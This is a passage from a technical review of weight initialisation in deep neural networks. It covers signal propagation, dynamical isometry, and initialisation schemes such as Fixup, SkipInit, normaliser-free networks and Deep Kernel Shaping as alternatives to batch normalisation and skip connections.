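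Suppose, for example, that each layer multiplies the squared size of a signal by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the mean squared size over many networks stays the same from layer to layer. But a typical network has about as many factors of 0.5 as of 1.5, and one of each multiplies the squared size by 0.75. After 100 layers, the typical squared size is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷, of its starting value. The mean stays the same because a few rare networks get far more factors of 1.5 than of 0.5, and their signals are enormous.

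A ReLU layer with He's weights behaves similarly, though its factors vary less. The squared activation of one unit, divided by its mean, has a variance of 5. The layer averages this over n units, so it multiplies the squared size of the signal by a factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n.

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out what happens when depth and width grow together. They looked at how much a whole ReLU network stretches a small change of its input in a fixed direction. Under He's rule with Gaussian weights, the logarithm of the squared stretch, after correcting for the sizes of the input and output layers, is approximately Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

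β = 5 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_d)

and n₁ to n_d are the widths of the layers. For any β, the mean of the squared stretch is exactly 1, but its median is e^(−β/2).

In a network with 100 layers of 1,000 units, β is 0.5 and the median is 0.78, so mean-field theory is roughly right. With 100 layers of 100 units, β is 5 and the median is 0.08. The initialisation rule is meant to hold the value at 1, but about two-thirds of random draws of this narrower network fall between 0.009 and 0.77, a nearly hundredfold range.

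Hanin had already shown that the spread of gradients grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. Gradients differ from one random draw to the next, so no learning rate chosen in advance suits a typical draw. They also differ within a single network, so a rate that suits some weights is far too large or too small for others. Whether this happens doesn't depend on the shape of the weight distribution, provided its variance follows He's rule. For a fixed depth and number of units, the sum is smallest when all layers have the same width.

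Hanin and Rolnick proved a similar result for the sizes of activations and tested whether the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths predicts how soon training starts. They trained ReLU networks on MNIST with layers of width 30 and 10 in three different orders, and others with a constant width of 15. All four designs have the same sum at a given depth, because 1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15, and they took a similar number of epochs to reach 20% test accuracy. Networks with a constant width of 20, which have a smaller sum, reached it sooner at every depth. All the runs used a learning rate of 0.01, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning the rate would help the narrower networks catch up.

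The effect also occurs with other activation functions. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, showed for a broad class of them that the ratio of depth to width acts as an effective depth, which controls both the fluctuations of single units and the correlations between them. Combette and colleagues saw the fluctuations directly in sine networks with layers of 512 units. In a single network with Gaussian weights, the correlation between two inputs fluctuated randomly from layer to layer, and only the average over groups of input pairs followed the mean-field curve. The fluctuations were much weaker with orthogonal weight matrices, which multiply the length of every vector by the same constant.

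### Setting the scale for the typical signal

He's rule keeps the mean squared signal constant across layers, but Kogler and colleagues propose keeping the typical signal constant instead. They study leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero. They proved that in a network of fixed width without biases, the logarithm of the signal's length, divided by the number of layers, approaches a constant λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, as depth grows. A typical signal has a length of about e^(λl) after l layers, so it vanishes if λ is negative and explodes if λ is positive.

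Under He's rule, λ is negative at every finite width. The table gives λ for α = 0.1 and the fraction of a typical signal's length that remains after 100 layers.

| Width | λ under He's rule | Length left after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.188 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 16 | −0.085 | 0.0002 |
| 32 | −0.040 | 0.02 |
| 128 | −0.010 | 0.4 |
| 1,024 | −0.001 | 0.9 |

For wide layers and a small α, λ is close to −5/(4n), which agrees with Hanin and Nica's formula once their squared stretch is converted to a length.

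Lyapunov initialisation chooses the standard deviation of the weights so that λ = 0. At width 8 the standard deviation is 0.600, compared with 0.498 under He initialisation, and at width 1,024 the two rules give almost the same value. In a narrow network, the larger weights keep the typical signal steady but make the mean square grow exponentially with depth, so no single scale can hold both steady.

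Even with λ set to zero, the logarithm of the signal's length varies randomly between draws of the weights, with a standard deviation proportional to the square root of the depth. Kogler and colleagues therefore suggest drawing several sets of weights and keeping the set whose average output length is closest to 1. The number of sets they suggest drawing is also proportional to the square root of the depth.

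The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU, for which a signal can disappear altogether. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, all n pre-activations in a layer are negative and the layer outputs only zeros. At width 10, the chance is about 0.1% per layer, or about 9% over 100 layers. Changing the scale of the weights does not change this probability.

Kogler and colleagues tested their rule on networks narrow enough for it to matter. One task was to learn the polynomial x⁵ + x² − x with 60 layers of two units each. Under He's rule the network computed almost exactly zero at the start, and after 10,000 steps its median training loss was 3.18, about what a constant output of zero would give. The loss was 0.63 with Lyapunov weights and 0.22 when they also selected the best of several draws. (These medians leave out the worst 20 of 100 runs for each method.)

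They also trained a network with 100 layers of 10 units on MNIST, tuning the training settings and repeating each method 100 times. Lyapunov initialisation gave much higher average test accuracy than the Glorot and He rules. Selecting among draws helped in the first few epochs but slightly worsened results later. Runs either failed to train or typically ended above 85% accuracy, so the averages were higher mostly because more runs trained successfully.

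## Does the gradient have to survive in every direction?

Setting χ₁ to 1 keeps the average squared gradient steady, but the gradient can still grow in some directions and shrink in others. If a network stretches half of all directions by a factor of 1.4 and shrinks the other half to almost nothing, the mean squared factor is still about 1, yet half of the gradient's components almost vanish before reaching the early layers. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that the network stretches every direction by a factor close to 1. To achieve it, researchers usually keep the size of the weights unchanged and change how the weights in each matrix relate to one another.

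The network's input-output Jacobian J describes this stretching. It turns a small sphere of input changes into an ellipsoid of output changes, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes relative to the sphere's radius. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transpose of J, which has the same singular values. In a very wide network, the mean squared singular value is χ₁ for one layer's Jacobian and χ₁ᴸ for the Jacobian of L layers.

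### How a product of random matrices loses directions

In a network without activation functions, J is just the product of the weight matrices. Take L square Gaussian matrices of width n and weight variance 1/n, so that the mean squared singular value is 1 for each matrix and for their product. As the width grows, the largest squared singular value of the product tends to

(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L,

a formula that Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, use as their starting point. For large L it grows roughly as 2.72 × L. Since the mean stays at 1, most of the other values must be small. Their geometric mean shows how small: it is e⁻¹ for one matrix, and determinants multiply, so it is e^(−L) for the product.

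| Layers | Largest squared singular value | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 28.5 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 273 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Unlike the fluctuations between random draws, this spread does not disappear as layers get wider. A vector in a random direction is a mixture of all the singular directions, so in a wide network its squared length is multiplied by the average factor, 1. The network preserves the vector's length but concentrates it in a few directions and loses the components in the others.

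Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so all its singular values are 1, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. A program can draw one at random by filling a matrix with Gaussian numbers and then making its columns perpendicular and of length 1. Multiplying the result by σ_w gives weights with the same variance, σ_w²/n, as Gaussian initialisation.

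### Learning times in linear networks

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) introduced the term dynamical isometry and worked out how depth affects training time in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Such a network amounts to a single matrix, but its output depends on a product of weights, so its training shows some of the same plateaus and sudden drops in loss seen in nonlinear networks.

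For inputs with uncorrelated components of equal variance, they split the task into separate patterns, each linking one direction of the input to one direction of the output. Let s be the strength that the data require for a pattern and u the strength that the network currently gives it. If each of L layers contributes an equal factor, gradient descent changes u at the rate

du/dt = L × u^(2 − 2/L) × (s − u).

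The factor L speeds up learning in deeper networks, but the largest safe learning rate falls as 1/L, which cancels the speedup. The number of training steps therefore hardly depends on depth unless u starts near zero, in which case the factor u^(2 − 2/L) makes early progress very slow. A deep product of Gaussian matrices has almost no strength in most directions, while an orthogonal product has strength 1 in all of them.

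The derivation assumes that the layers don't mix patterns, which random orthogonal weights don't guarantee. Saxe and colleagues therefore tested these weights on MNIST in linear networks of up to 100 layers, with 1,000 units per hidden layer. At each depth they tried 20 learning rates and counted the steps until the training error was close to its minimum. The number of steps grew with depth under Glorot's scaling but not with orthogonal weights. The difference was modest at around six layers, a common depth at the time.

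These results concern trainability alone. In the case that Saxe and colleagues solved, every stable end point computes the same function if the hidden layers are wide enough, so the initial weights can change only how soon the network reaches that function. Their analysis also suggests how pre-training might help optimisation. In their linear networks on MNIST, layer-by-layer pre-training gave the same depth-independent learning times as orthogonal weights.

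### Adding the activation function

With activation functions, each layer also multiplies small changes by the slopes φ′ of its units, so J becomes a product of alternating weight matrices and diagonal matrices of slopes. Pennington and colleagues calculated its singular values with free probability, which extends the idea of independence to large random matrices. The mean of a product of independent random numbers is the product of their means. A similar rule covers the whole spectrum for matrices that are "free" of each other, which roughly means that their directions have no systematic alignment. Each spectrum has a function called its S-transform, and the S-transform of a product is the product of the S-transforms. The method multiplies the S-transforms of the weights and the squared slopes over all L layers, then converts the result back into singular values.

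The calculation assumes infinite width and the same pre-activation variance q* in every layer. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derived a simple formula for the spread. When χ₁ = 1, the squared singular values of J have mean 1 and variance

L × (v + g).

Here v is the variance of the squared slopes divided by the square of their mean, and g is 1 for Gaussian weights and 0 for orthogonal ones. The table gives this variance for 100 layers. Hard tanh approximates tanh with straight lines, with slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 outside.

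| Activation function | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 0 | 100 |
| ReLU | 100 | 200 |
| Hard tanh, q* = 1 | 46 | 146 |
| Hard tanh, q* = 0.1 | 0.16 | 100 |

ReLU networks cannot reach dynamical isometry with either Gaussian or orthogonal weights. About half the units in a layer have slope 0 whatever the size of the signal, so each layer erases about half of its directions, and the factor of 2 in He initialisation only enlarges the others. With orthogonal weights, the largest squared singular value of a 100-layer ReLU network is about 270, almost the same as for a linear network with Gaussian weights.

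Hard tanh has slope 1 for small signals, so reducing q* brings almost every unit into its linear range. Moving along the edge of chaos towards σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0 reduces q* while keeping χ₁ at 1. With orthogonal weights, the network can be nearly isometric at any chosen depth L, provided no more than about 1/L of the units fall outside the linear range. Tanh behaves similarly. With Gaussian weights, the term g remains, so the variance still grows with depth.

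The 2018 paper extended this to unlimited depth by choosing a smaller q* for each deeper network. With orthogonal weights, the variance then stays constant and the whole distribution of singular values converges to a fixed shape. Pennington and colleagues also proved that no such limit exists for weights with unequal singular values if the activation function has slope 1 at zero. ReLU causes difficulty because its kink is at zero. Moving the kink half a unit to the left keeps small signals on the linear part, and orthogonal weights then work as they do with hard tanh.

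### Does isometry speed up training?

In their 2017 paper, Pennington and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 with networks of 200 layers and 400 units per layer. All the networks were initialised at the edge of chaos, so their singular values differed in spread but not in mean. They compared tanh with σ_w² = 1.05, tanh with σ_w² = 2, and ReLU with σ_w² = 2, using Gaussian and orthogonal weights for each. They used four optimisers, chose the learning rate separately for every combination, and averaged the results over 30 random draws.

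Orthogonal weights helped greatly in the tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05, where the formula gives a variance of a little under 1, compared with about 200 for Gaussian weights. They made little difference in the other two networks, as predicted. The most isometric network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU network. In the tanh network with the smaller weights, switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights changed the learning speed more than switching optimisers did. Each setting had its own learning rate, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

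Another experiment measured how many SGD steps orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach about 25% accuracy. With the best learning rate, the number of steps grew only as the square root of the depth. Networks with smaller q* tolerated higher learning rates, which explains much of their speed. Because 25% is a low threshold, the result describes the start of training better than the end.

Networks learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy when q* began at a small value above zero, not when they started with perfect isometry. The singular values stayed close together for some time during training, and they did so longest at this same value of q*. The higher accuracy could indicate a bias towards better solutions, but faster learning alone would also raise test accuracy after a fixed number of steps. Training doesn't preserve isometry indefinitely. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*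 (2026) cites 2019 work by Oymak and colleagues, which found that trained networks often have a few large singular values and linked this separation to generalisation.

### Plain networks with 10,000 layers

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) applied the theory to convolutional networks without skip connections or normalisation. The edge of chaos lies at the same settings as in fully connected networks. On MNIST, networks of 10 to 600 layers again trained up to a depth of about 6ξ.

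They adapted a method from wavelet theory for building orthogonal filters, so that a convolution would preserve the length of every signal. They then trained 4,000-layer tanh networks on MNIST, initialised with either Gaussian or orthogonal weights of the same variance. The Gaussian network was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, while the orthogonal one exceeded 60% within one pass through the data and reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

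Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10 with orthogonal filters. All reached 100% training accuracy except the deepest, whose training they stopped early, but test accuracy fell as depth increased. It was about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only slightly better than a fully connected one, which has no built-in information about how pixels are arranged.

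They traced the decline to the way the initial weights were spread across each filter. A filter with equal variance at every position mixes each point of the image with its neighbours, and thousands of such layers blur away spatial detail. The theory describes this through the covariances between positions. For a one-dimensional filter of width 3 at the edge of chaos, a component of these covariances that repeats every eight positions shrinks by a factor of about 0.80 per layer, so only 0.002% of it is left after 50 layers. Components that are uniform across the image keep their size, so the average gradient can look normal while the network loses the layout of the image.

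Their remedy, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, puts an orthogonal matrix at the centre of each filter and zeros everywhere else. At the start, each layer mixes the channels at each position but does not mix positions, so all spatial patterns survive equally. Training can then fill in the other weights. With this initialisation, 10,000-layer networks reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. The number of passes through the data needed for training did not depend on depth between 1,250 and 10,000 layers.

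This is evidence for the bias account as well as the trainability account. The 2,048-layer network with evenly spread filters fitted its training data perfectly but generalised worse than the far deeper network with centred filters, so depth can't explain its lower accuracy. Both networks had critical total weight variance, so the difference came from how that variance was distributed across the filter rather than from σ_w. Xiao and colleagues also spread Gaussian weights across the filter in five ways, and the more evenly they spread them, the faster test accuracy fell with depth. Deep Gaussian networks learn slowly, which could explain some of that decline.

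Even with good initialisation, adding layers beyond some tens or hundreds did not improve test accuracy. The 82% result was also low partly because an early step shrank the images to save computation. A 50-layer network without this step reached 89.9%, about the best result then known for a tanh network. Xiao and colleagues concluded that skip connections and batch normalisation probably improve what a network can learn, as well as making it trainable.

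### Does isometry hold at the critical point?

Combette and colleagues argue that tanh and sine networks lose isometry at great depth even with orthogonal weights. At the critical point on the edge of chaos, where σ_w = 1 and there are no biases, the mean squared singular value of J falls in proportion to 1/L. This is much slower than exponential decay, but the mean still tends to zero.

The cause is the slow fading of the signal at this point. Since the network is almost linear there, it shrinks small changes by about the same factor as the signal. If q₀ is the variance of the pre-activations at the start and q_L their variance after L layers, the mean squared singular value is therefore about q_L/q₀. At the critical point, q falls by about 2q² per layer, which gives

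q_L/q₀ ≈ 1/(1 + 2q₀L).

For q₀ = 0.1, this is about 0.05 after 100 layers and 0.005 after 1,000.

The standard deviation of the squared singular values, relative to their mean, grows as √L with Gaussian weights but approaches a constant with orthogonal ones. Each tanh layer with orthogonal weights adds about 8q² to the relative variance. Because q shrinks with depth, these additions fall as 2/l², where l is the layer's number, and their sum is finite. The gradient therefore shrinks by roughly similar factors in different directions. Combette and colleagues confirmed both rates of decay in sine networks with 256 layers of 256 units.

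Both groups take the width to infinity before the depth, so the order of the limits doesn't explain their disagreement. They differ in what happens to q as depth grows. Pennington and colleagues assume that inputs start at q* and stay there, so q_L/q₀ equals 1. In their most isometric network, small random biases and a σ_w slightly above 1 keep q* above zero. Combette and colleagues remove the biases and set σ_w to exactly 1, so q keeps falling. They object that Pennington and colleagues assumed that q converges quickly to q*, whereas convergence is slow at the critical point.

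The objection matters for inputs that do not start at q*. For tanh near the critical point, the distance from q* takes about 1/(2q*) layers to fall to 37% of its initial value, or about 20 layers when q* is 0.025. If the inputs start with a variance larger than q*, J shrinks along with the signal until q settles. Scaling the inputs to match q* prevents this shrinkage.

The two results are compatible because they apply under different conditions. At any fixed depth, a tanh network with orthogonal weights can come as close to isometry as desired if its signals are small enough. Even at the critical point, a 100-layer network with q₀ = 0.0005 has a mean squared singular value of about 0.9. If the input size is fixed and depth grows without limit, isometry fails at the critical point. Random biases can instead keep the average gradient steady, but at a fixed setting they make all inputs look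 alike once the network is deep enough.

Shrinking the gradient equally in every direction is also less harmful than shrinking it by widely different amounts. A higher learning rate can make up for a gradient that is ten times too small in every direction, but no single rate suits directions whose gradients differ by many orders of magnitude. Combette and colleagues themselves conclude from their analysis of the neural tangent kernel that losing isometry does not prevent controlled learning.

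Orthogonal weights have another advantage in networks of finite width. With Gaussian weights, random variation in signal size builds up with depth, mostly because the matrices don't preserve lengths exactly. Orthogonal matrices do, which leaves a relative variance of order 1/n, where n is the width, that does not build up with depth.

This effect may explain some of the speed that Pennington and colleagues attributed to isometry. Their formulas describe a Jacobian between layers of equal width, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten outputs. Combette and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of outputs, the spread of the end-to-end singular values vanishes as width grows, for both Gaussian and orthogonal weights. The networks in the 2017 experiments were half as deep as they were wide, and the 10,000-layer convolutional networks had only 128 channels per layer, so neither was close to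 the infinite-width limit. The experiments changed the spread of singular values and the finite-width fluctuations together, so we can't determine from them how much each contributed to the speed.

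## Can initialisation replace normalisation and skip connections?

Xiao and colleagues trained plain networks with thousands of layers, but most image classifiers of the time had two extra components, skip connections and normalisation layers. A ResNet, or residual network, uses both. It is a chain of blocks, and each block adds its input x to the output of a few layers called the residual branch:

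x_new = x + f(x).

The standard normalisation layer in these networks is batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each unit's values over the current batch of examples, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Several groups have removed normalisation, skip connections or both, and tried to compensate with better initialisation. If these components only help signals cross the network, a network that carries signals equally well without them should train as fast and generalise as well.

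### Why residual networks need smaller branches

He initialisation suits a plain stack of layers but not a residual network. It gives each branch's output the same variance as its input. The two are uncorrelated because the weights have mean zero, so adding them doubles the variance. After 50 blocks the variance has grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Multiplying every branch's output by 1/√50 means each block adds only 2% to the variance, so the total growth over 50 blocks is 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7. With L blocks and branches scaled by 1/√L, the total growth stays below e ≈ 2.72 however large L is.

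Exploding outputs also make gradients explode, as Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) proved in *Fixup Initialization*. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights W of the last layer by a constant multiplies the outputs by the same constant. It follows that the gradient of those weights has a size of at least

(loss − H) / ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of the weights and H is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. H is at most 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A variance of 10¹⁵ means outputs in the tens of millions, so the loss is of that order too, and the gradient is enormous.

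Dividing each block's output by √2 keeps the variance constant, but half of the variance after each block then comes from that block's random layers. After 50 blocks, the input carried by the skip connections alone accounts for only 2⁻⁵⁰ of the variance.

### What batch normalisation does at the start

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, showed that batch normalisation shrinks the branches automatically. On a branch, it gives the layers a signal of variance 1, whatever the size of x. Under He's rule, the branch's output also has a variance of about 1. Each block therefore adds 1 to the variance, which is about l when the signal enters block l. The branch supplies only 1/(l + 1) of the variance leaving that block, or about 2% at block 50. Most blocks in a deep network therefore begin close to the identity function,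 which returns its input unchanged. Measurements in random networks matched this calculation. When De and Smith put the normalisation layers on the skip path instead, where normalisation does not shrink the branches relative to the skip path, very deep networks failed to train.

Without skip connections, batch normalisation makes gradients explode. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that no choice of initial weight variance or activation function can prevent this.

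A wide ReLU network shows why the weight variance doesn't help. After normalisation, the pre-activations have variance 1 across examples, and the ReLU outputs have variance ½(1 − 1/π) ≈ 0.34. The weights scale this variance to 0.34σ_w², and the next normalisation layer divides by that amount to restore a variance of 1. In the backward pass, normalisation divides the squared gradient by 0.34σ_w², the weights multiply it by σ_w², and the ReLU slopes halve it. The σ_w² cancels, leaving a factor of 0.5/0.34 ≈ 1.47 per layer. Luther and Seung found the same factor when they centred every unit at initialisation. Over 50 layers, this factor multiplies the mean squared gradient by about 2 × 10⁸.

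Yang and colleagues found that keeping the network close to linear reduces the explosion of gradients, and that they become much more uniform after a single training step. But batch normalisation is a poor substitute for skip connections in very deep networks. In *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) trained ReLU networks without skip connections on ImageNet using SGD. At 50 layers, batch normalisation raised accuracy from 63.7% to 72.6%. At 101 layers it raised it only from 41.6% to 43.4%, while a standard ResNet of that depth reached 77.9%.

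### Fixup and SkipInit

Fixup (Zhang et al., 2019) removes normalisation but keeps the skip connections. It is designed so that the first SGD step changes the network's output by a similar amount at any depth. The updates to the L residual branches push the output in similar directions, so their effects add up, and each branch should contribute about 1/L of the total change.

To see what this requires, imagine a branch that multiplies its input by a₁, a₂, … a_m in turn. The gradient of one factor is proportional to the product of the others. Changing that factor then changes the output in proportion to the same product again, so the total effect is proportional to its square. The product of the other factors must therefore be about 1/√L. Fixup achieves this in three steps:

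1. Set the last layer of each branch, and the network's final classification layer, to zero.
2. Initialise the other layers with a standard rule such as He's, and multiply the weights inside branches by L^(−1/(2m−2)), where m is the number of layers in a branch. With 50 branches of two layers each, this factor is 0.14.
3. Add a learnable multiplier, starting at 1, to each branch, and a learnable bias, starting at 0, before each layer and activation function.

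After one pass through CIFAR-10, Fixup matched batch normalisation's test accuracy at depths of up to 10,000 layers. It used the learning rate normally used for batch normalisation, at which dividing blocks by √2 failed beyond 100 layers.

However, Fixup's final test accuracy was lower. A 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet had a test error of 23.6% with batch normalisation, 27.6% with Fixup and 31.5% with Xavier initialisation. The Fixup network had lower training error than the batch-normalised one, so slow training doesn't explain the four-point gap between them. Adding Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced Fixup's error to 24.0% and the normalised network's to 23.3%. In translation models, which already used strong dropout, Fixup matched or slightly beat layer normalisation.

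De and Smith tested whether shrinking the branches is enough without Fixup's other steps. Their method, SkipInit, multiplies each branch by a single learnable number α that starts at 0 or 1/√L. With α = 0, every block starts as exactly the identity, and the branches become active as training changes α. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at the best learning rate from a wide range. A dash means no rate worked.

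| Method | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| SkipInit, α = 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| SkipInit, α = 1/√L | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| SkipInit, α = 1 | 93.0 | – | – |
| Blocks divided by √2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | – |

SkipInit made 1,000-layer networks trainable, with training losses similar to those under batch normalisation. The last row confirms that a steady variance is not enough. De and Smith also found that either of Fixup's first two steps was enough on its own, whereas Zhang and colleagues had considered the second essential. Later theory points to the same scaling. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes an analysis of linear residual networks in which training has a well-defined infinite-depth limit only if branches shrink as 1/√L.

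On ImageNet, De and Smith tuned the learning rate separately for each method, using a slightly different 50-layer ResNet from the one in the Fixup paper. With batches of 256 images, accuracy was 75.0% with batch normalisation, 74.8% with Fixup and 74.9% with SkipInit. Part of Fixup's original four-point deficit may therefore have come from its training settings. With batches of 4,096, Fixup fell to 73.0% and SkipInit to 70.8%, while batch normalisation stayed at 74.9%. Large batches need high learning rates to train efficiently, and batch normalisation keeps training stable at higher rates than these initialisations do.

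### Closing the gap in test accuracy

Batch normalisation also acts as a regulariser. Each example's activations depend on which other examples are in its batch, which adds noise. De and Smith varied the number of images in a batch and found that training loss fell steadily as the number rose above two, but test accuracy peaked at around 64. Less noise helped the network fit its training data but eventually harmed generalisation. SkipInit with dropout beat batch normalisation when they trained with small batches.

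Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, found that batch normalisation also helps by removing the shift in units' averages that Luther and Seung had measured in plain ReLU networks. Without batch normalisation, the shifts build up from block to block, because the randomly drawn weights entering a unit rarely average to exactly zero.

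Their normaliser-free networks remove the shift by subtracting the mean from the weights entering each unit and rescaling them to a fixed variance. They also divide each branch's input by its predicted standard deviation and multiply its output by a small constant, usually 0.2. The weight correction applies at every training step, so it is more than an initialisation rule.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy, in percent, for 288-layer ResNets. The extra regularisation is dropout and stochastic depth, which switches off random branches during training.

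| Method | Without extra regularisation | With extra regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixup | 76.2 | 78.4 |
| SkipInit | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| Normaliser-free | 78.1 | 79.5 |
| Batch normalisation | 78.8 | 79.5 |

Without the extra regularisation, normaliser-free networks had higher training accuracy than normalised ones but lower test accuracy. Adding the regularisation closed the gap. Fixup and SkipInit remained about a point behind, although they needed half the learning rate to train stably.

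Two of the five unregularised normaliser-free runs at this depth collapsed during training. Their weights had not grown especially large, but their singular values had become very uneven. Brock and colleagues concluded that good signal propagation at the start is generally necessary for stable training but "not always sufficient", so they preferred constraints that last throughout training.

A follow-up by Brock, De and colleagues (2021), *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, dealt with large batches by limiting each unit's gradient to a small fraction of the size of its weights. The resulting models, NFNets, trained stably with batches of 4,096 images and reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for models trained without extra data. The same models with batch normalisation were slightly less accurate and took 20% to 40% longer to train.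 NFNets overfitted badly without strong dropout and data augmentation.

If the noise from batch normalisation helps mainly by preventing overfitting, it should matter less when data are plentiful. The follow-up compared ResNets with and without batch normalisation after pre-training on 300 million labelled images. After further training on ImageNet, the networks without it were more accurate in all 12 comparisons, usually by about one percentage point. Smith, Brock and colleagues later pre-trained NFNets on an even larger dataset (*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, 2023). These networks reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, matching vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation.

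Initialisation reproduced batch normalisation's main effect on early training, but not its regularisation or its tolerance of high learning rates. The difference in test accuracy meets the criterion for an inductive bias, since the networks without normalisation fitted their training data at least as well but generalised worse. But most of this bias seems to come from noise during training, not from the initial weights. Batch normalisation also changes the effective learning rate as the weights grow or shrink.

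Normalisation may also influence which features a network uses. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with added colour cues that usually matched the labels. Accuracy on clean images was 78.1% with batch normalisation and 69.8% without normalisation. The paper attributes the gap to an interaction between batch normalisation and weight decay. The comparison used one random seed and the same learning rate for both networks, so it is weak evidence that they favour different features.

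Results in other architectures are mixed. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a large weather-forecasting model, has no normalisation layers and keeps its activations in range with an adapted form of He's rule. *Poolformer* (2025), a model for long sequences such as audio, could not be trained without normalisation "even with careful initialization". It also overfitted when the last layers of its branches started at full scale, which suggests that the initial scale of the branches can affect generalisation even with normalisation.

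### Removing skip connections as well

In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) introduce Deep Kernel Shaping, which removes both components. The method starts from the correlation map of the whole network, which gives the correlation between two outputs as a function of the correlation between their inputs. Setting χ₁ to 1 fixes only the slope of this map at a correlation of 1. Under He's rule, correlations still drift towards 1, and two unrelated inputs reach a correlation of about 0.99 after 50 ReLU layers.

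Deep Kernel Shaping corrects the map by changing the activation function φ to

γ × (φ(αx + β) + δ).

It chooses the four constants before training to meet four conditions. Unrelated inputs must stay unrelated, and the slope of the whole network's map at 1 must be a modest number such as 1.5, which means a χ₁ of about 1.004 per layer in a plain 100-layer network. A slope of exactly 1 would make the network linear. The other two conditions keep the signal's variance at 1 and stop small errors in it from growing. The constants don't change which functions the network can represent, since its weights and biases could produce the same scaling and shifting.

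Martens and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with 101-layer networks, tuning the learning rate automatically throughout each run. The plain networks trained as fast as a standard ResNet with K-FAC, an optimiser that uses estimates of the loss's curvature to adjust its steps, but more slowly with SGD. K-FAC was not enough by itself, since plain networks initialised at the edge of chaos instead still trained more slowly with it. When they restored the skip connections but not the normalisation, SGD could match the speed of a standard ResNet.

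Test accuracy was a few points lower than for standard ResNets, even when training was equally fast. Martens and colleagues suggested that the gap could come from losing the noise of batch normalisation or from "a subtle change in the inductive bias".

The method works less well with ReLU. Scaling ReLU's input by a positive constant has the same effect as scaling its output, so the method has only three useful constants to meet four conditions. Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore use leaky ReLU and adjust its slope for negative inputs. They choose the slope so that the whole network would give two unrelated inputs a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. For 50 plain layers and a target of 0.9, the slope is about 0.4. The variance stays constant and χ₁ is exactly 1, as under He's rule, so only the rest of the correlation map changes.

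This raised the accuracy of a plain 101-layer network trained with SGD from 41.6% to 70.0%. The table compares the ImageNet accuracy (%) of plain networks using this method with that of standard ResNets after 90 and 180 passes through the data.

| Depth and optimiser | ResNet, 90 | Plain, 90 | ResNet, 180 | Plain, 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, K-FAC | 76.4 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| 50 layers, SGD | 76.3 | 71.0 | 76.6 | 72.3 |
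| 101 layers, K-FAC | 77.8 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 75.9 |
| 101 layers, SGD | 77.9 | 70.0 | 77.6 | 73.8 |

The gaps shrank with longer training, so much of the deficit probably came from slow training and not from a worse bias. In a longer experiment with 50-layer plain networks, SGD eventually reached the same accuracy as K-FAC, but needed just over twice as many passes. Restoring the skip connections without batch normalisation brought the 50-layer network to 76.4% with K-FAC and 76.0% with SGD after 90 passes, close to or level with the standard ResNet. (All the networks without batch normalisation used dropout before the last layer.)

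Transformers without normalisation or skip connections have been similarly slow to train. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites a version that needed about five times as many training steps to match the standard transformer.

Skip connections seem to help training in a way that good initialisation doesn't replace. Zhang and colleagues proved that a plain network with their leaky ReLU has the same correlation map at initialisation as a ResNet of equal depth with suitably weighted skip connections. Yet SGD trained plain networks much more slowly than residual ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a plain network's loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, which would slow SGD but affect K-FAC less.

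## What does initialisation do in transformers?

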